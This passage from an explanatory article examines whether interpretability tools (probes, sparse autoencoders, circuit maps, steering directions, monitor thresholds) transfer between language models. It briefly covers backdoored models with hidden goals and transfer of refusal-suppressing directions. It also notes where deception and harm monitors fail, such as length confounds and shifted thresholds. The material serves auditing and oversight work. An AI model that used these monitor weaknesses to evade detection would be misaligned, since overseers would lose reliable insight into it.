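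The probes kept working even though the direction from harmless to harmful prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°. A rotation of 30° still leaves 87% of the original separation along the old direction (cos 30° = 0.87), and the reasoning models' activity shifted partly along directions in which the prompts hardly differed. By contrast, two unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.016 (1/√4096). The old probe would run without an error on a separately trained model of the same width, but there would be no particular reason to expect it to work.

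Tsatsos also describes earlier work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), who trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared. A direction that revealed the trigger in one model also worked in models with different hidden goals, but only if they came from the same base model.

Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model often work on its chat version too, but less reliably. The usual test replaces a layer's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measures how much of the model's ability to predict text remains. Kissane and colleagues found in 2024, according to Tsatsos, that an autoencoder from the base version of Mistral 7B preserved 98.85% of this ability in the chat version, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat version itself. But for Gemma 2B, the base model's autoencoder reconstructed the chat model's activity poorly.

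Feature labels can be wrong on a second model even when the autoencoder reconstructs that model's activations well. Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders trained on base models on chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Reconstruction was only 7% to 8% worse, but features became active in different patterns. For instance, a feature labelled "medical advice" could also become active on other texts. Labels are harder to reuse between separately trained models, since even autoencoders trained on the same model differ in many of their features.

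Circuit maps also seem to remain usable after some kinds of fine-tuning. Tsatsos cites Prakash and colleagues, who traced how a model keeps track of which object has which property and found that the same components did this more strongly in the fine-tuned version. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared individual neurons in fine-tuned models with their base versions and also found that fine-tuning reused functions the neurons already had.

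Safety training can be an exception. According to Tsatsos, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that how a model computes a refusal depends on the fine-tuning method, and that some methods create a distinct mechanism. This matters because inspectors often need to vouch for refusal behaviour. For separately trained models, He and colleagues' comparison of five GPT-2 seeds suggests that an old circuit map can help narrow the search for important heads to certain layers, but cannot identify the heads.

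### Translating between separately trained models

If two models represent a concept in different directions, an inspector can try to learn a translation. The usual method runs the same ordinary text through models A and B and fits a linear map that predicts B's activity from A's:

B's activity ≈ M · (A's activity) + b

A steering direction is a change in activity, so the constant b cancels out and one multiplies the direction by M. A probe needs the opposite map, because it reads activity instead of changing it. If N predicts A's activity from B's, then for a probe w

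w · (N · B's activity + c) = (Nᵀw) · (B's activity) + w·c

so the probe for model B is Nᵀw. Neither map requires examples of the concept that the inspector wants to detect.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested such maps on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, using probes for truthfulness and sentiment. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. For example, if the target model's own probe had an AUC of 0.90 and the transferred probe had 0.84, then with chance at 0.50 the transferred probe would keep 0.34/0.40, or 85%.

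After transfer, steering directions kept less of their effect than probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons, but only three of the 12 gave a clear result by the cutoffs Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. Even within one model, the best direction for detecting a concept was usually not the best one for changing it. So a successful probe transfer is not enough reason to steer a model with the same direction.

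The three models have different architectures, so this experiment shows that a fitted map can recover a lot without a shared architecture, but not how much sharing one would help. Within a single model family, *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports steering Llama 3 8B with directions from the versions with 1 and 3 billion weights. The map came from the vectors each model uses to score output tokens. In most cases, the transferred directions had similar effects to the originals.

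An inspector also has to decide which layers of the two models to match. Matching them by relative depth is simple, but *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) found that a learned matching worked much better for transferring directions that suppress refusals.

A map can also preserve the wrong property. *Rift* (2026) tested probes for deception across model families and found that transfer became more fragile once the honest and deceptive prompts had the same length, so some of the apparent agreement may have come from length rather than deception. General similarity scores do not solve this problem. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that two models can place the same inputs nearest to each other but at different distances. A linear probe may need more similarity than such a score measures, so the inspector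 has to test the probe itself on the second model.

### Thresholds and strengths

An alarm threshold set on one model may not work on a second, even if the transferred probe has a perfect AUC. Suppose three harmless prompts score 1, 2 and 3 in model A, three harmful ones score 4, 5 and 6, and the alarm is set at 3.5. If every score is 2 points higher in model B, the AUC is still 1 because the harmful prompts still score above the harmless ones, but two of the three harmless prompts now set off the alarm.

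Such shifts can be very large between separately trained models. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiment, the average variance of a single dimension within a class of texts was about 0.01 in Llama and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma, so a typical spread was more than 600 times as large in Gemma. Llama and Gemma have different architectures, but the rescaled ReLU units described earlier show that two networks with the same architecture can also use different scales.

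Thresholds can fail even when the model stays the same. When Tsatsos tested probes on new prompts, they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. The probes were partly detecting the appearance of harm, and their advantage over a text-only classifier fell from 0.15–0.20 AUC on the original type of prompt to 0.03–0.20 on the new set.

The strength of a steering direction needs adjusting for the same reason. *VERS* (2026) describes a direction that makes Qwen3 models reason more briefly and express less doubt. The researchers used linear maps to transfer it from a model with 1.7 billion weights to all the larger models tested, up to 235 billion, but they had to tune its strength for each one.

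### Making a new analysis cheaper

An inspector can reduce the work enough to repeat the analysis on a new model instead of transferring old results. One option is to train a single dictionary on two models at once. Minder and colleagues (2025) did this for base and chat models, using a method called a crosscoder to identify which features the two share and which are new in the chat model. An inspector could then keep the labels for shared features and concentrate on the new ones, after checking that the differences come from the models and not from the dictionary's training.

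An inspector could also reuse an automated method for choosing neurons, running it again on each new model whether or not that model's neurons match the last one's. Shone and Dunlap had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons, using automatically written descriptions and the passages that activated each neuron most. The chosen neurons needed no labelled examples or further training. They generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than trained classifiers, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

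Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team previously tried mainly to break models into components and fully describe how these produce behaviour. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now focuses on work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It investigates the causes of unwanted behaviour and monitors models' internal activity, partly because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down.

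According to Lindsey, translating internal activity into text is proving easier, and such tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main defence. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* are one tool of this kind. One copy of Claude learns to describe an activity pattern in words, and another learns to rebuild the pattern from the description. If the rebuilt pattern is close to the original, the description must have captured much of the information, though some of its statements may still be false. The tool helped researchers find the training data that made an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answer some English questions in other languages.

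Anthropic has released the code, so other researchers can repeat the procedure, but a trained reader is specific to its model. *VERS* tested this by using linear maps to connect a reader trained on the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights to two larger models. The descriptions recovered 33% to 39% of the variation in the larger models' activity, compared with 63% for the reader's own model. They also carried only a weak signal specific to the larger models. Training a reader takes a lot of compute even for the small model, so an inspector might use a mapped one for a first look, but would miss much of what a new reader could find.

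### A verified circuit and a second model

Suppose an inspector has verified a circuit in model A and now receives model B, which has the same architecture. For example, let A and B be seeds 81 and 343, two of the GPT-2 models that He and colleagues studied. They differ only in seed, and both almost always choose the right name in sentences about John and Mary. The inspector claims that replacing the outputs of two particular heads switches A's answer more than 95% of the time, and the actual rate is 97.5%.

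The inspector should first find out whether B descends from A. They can ask for training records, and they can run the same prompts through both models and compare the activity. Tsatsos found cosine similarities of 0.79 to 0.96 between base models and the reasoning models made from them, and at least 0.9998 after reinforcement learning alone. High similarity across many prompts would suggest common ancestry. Low similarity would not prove that the models compute differently, because their units may be in a different order. Here, the records and the activity should both indicate that B was trained separately.

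Next, the inspector should test B's behaviour, including on unusual sentences for which rival rules give different answers. They can then work through the results they had for A:

| Result from A | If B was fine-tuned from A | If B was trained separately |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit map | Repeat the interventions on the same heads, then look for new routes to the answer | Search all the heads again, then repeat the interventions |
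| Feature labels | Check which texts now activate each feature that matters | Train and label a new dictionary, or test a translated one |
| Probe | Apply it unchanged and measure its AUC on labelled examples | Fit a map or train a new probe, then measure its AUC |
| Steering direction | Adjust its strength, then measure the intended effect and any side effects on unrelated text | Map it or extract a new direction, then do the same |
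| Alarm threshold | Reset it using B's scores on harmless inputs, then count missed harmful ones | Do the same |

The inspector can't reuse the head numbers from A because B is a separate run, so they have to search B's heads again. The results from A suggest starting with layers 8 to 10. The best pair switches B's answer only 90.5% of the time, so the claim about two heads is false for B. The best set of three succeeds 99.0% of the time, so the inspector can make a new claim about three heads, which they should confirm on fresh sentences.

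A successful intervention shows that these heads can control the answer, but B may have another way to reach it. To look for one, the inspector can disable the three heads and see whether B still chooses the right name. They should also repeat the test with differently worded sentences.

If the inspector also has a monitor that reads A's activity, its threshold needs a separate check on B. They could run 1,000 harmless inputs through B and set the alarm so that 10 trigger it, a false-alarm rate of about 1%. A new sample of the same size would typically give between 0.6% and 1.4%, so a stricter target would require more inputs. The check also needs new harmful examples, including some without obvious keywords. Otherwise the monitor could pass by recognising the words, even if the transferred probe no longer detected what it was meant to.
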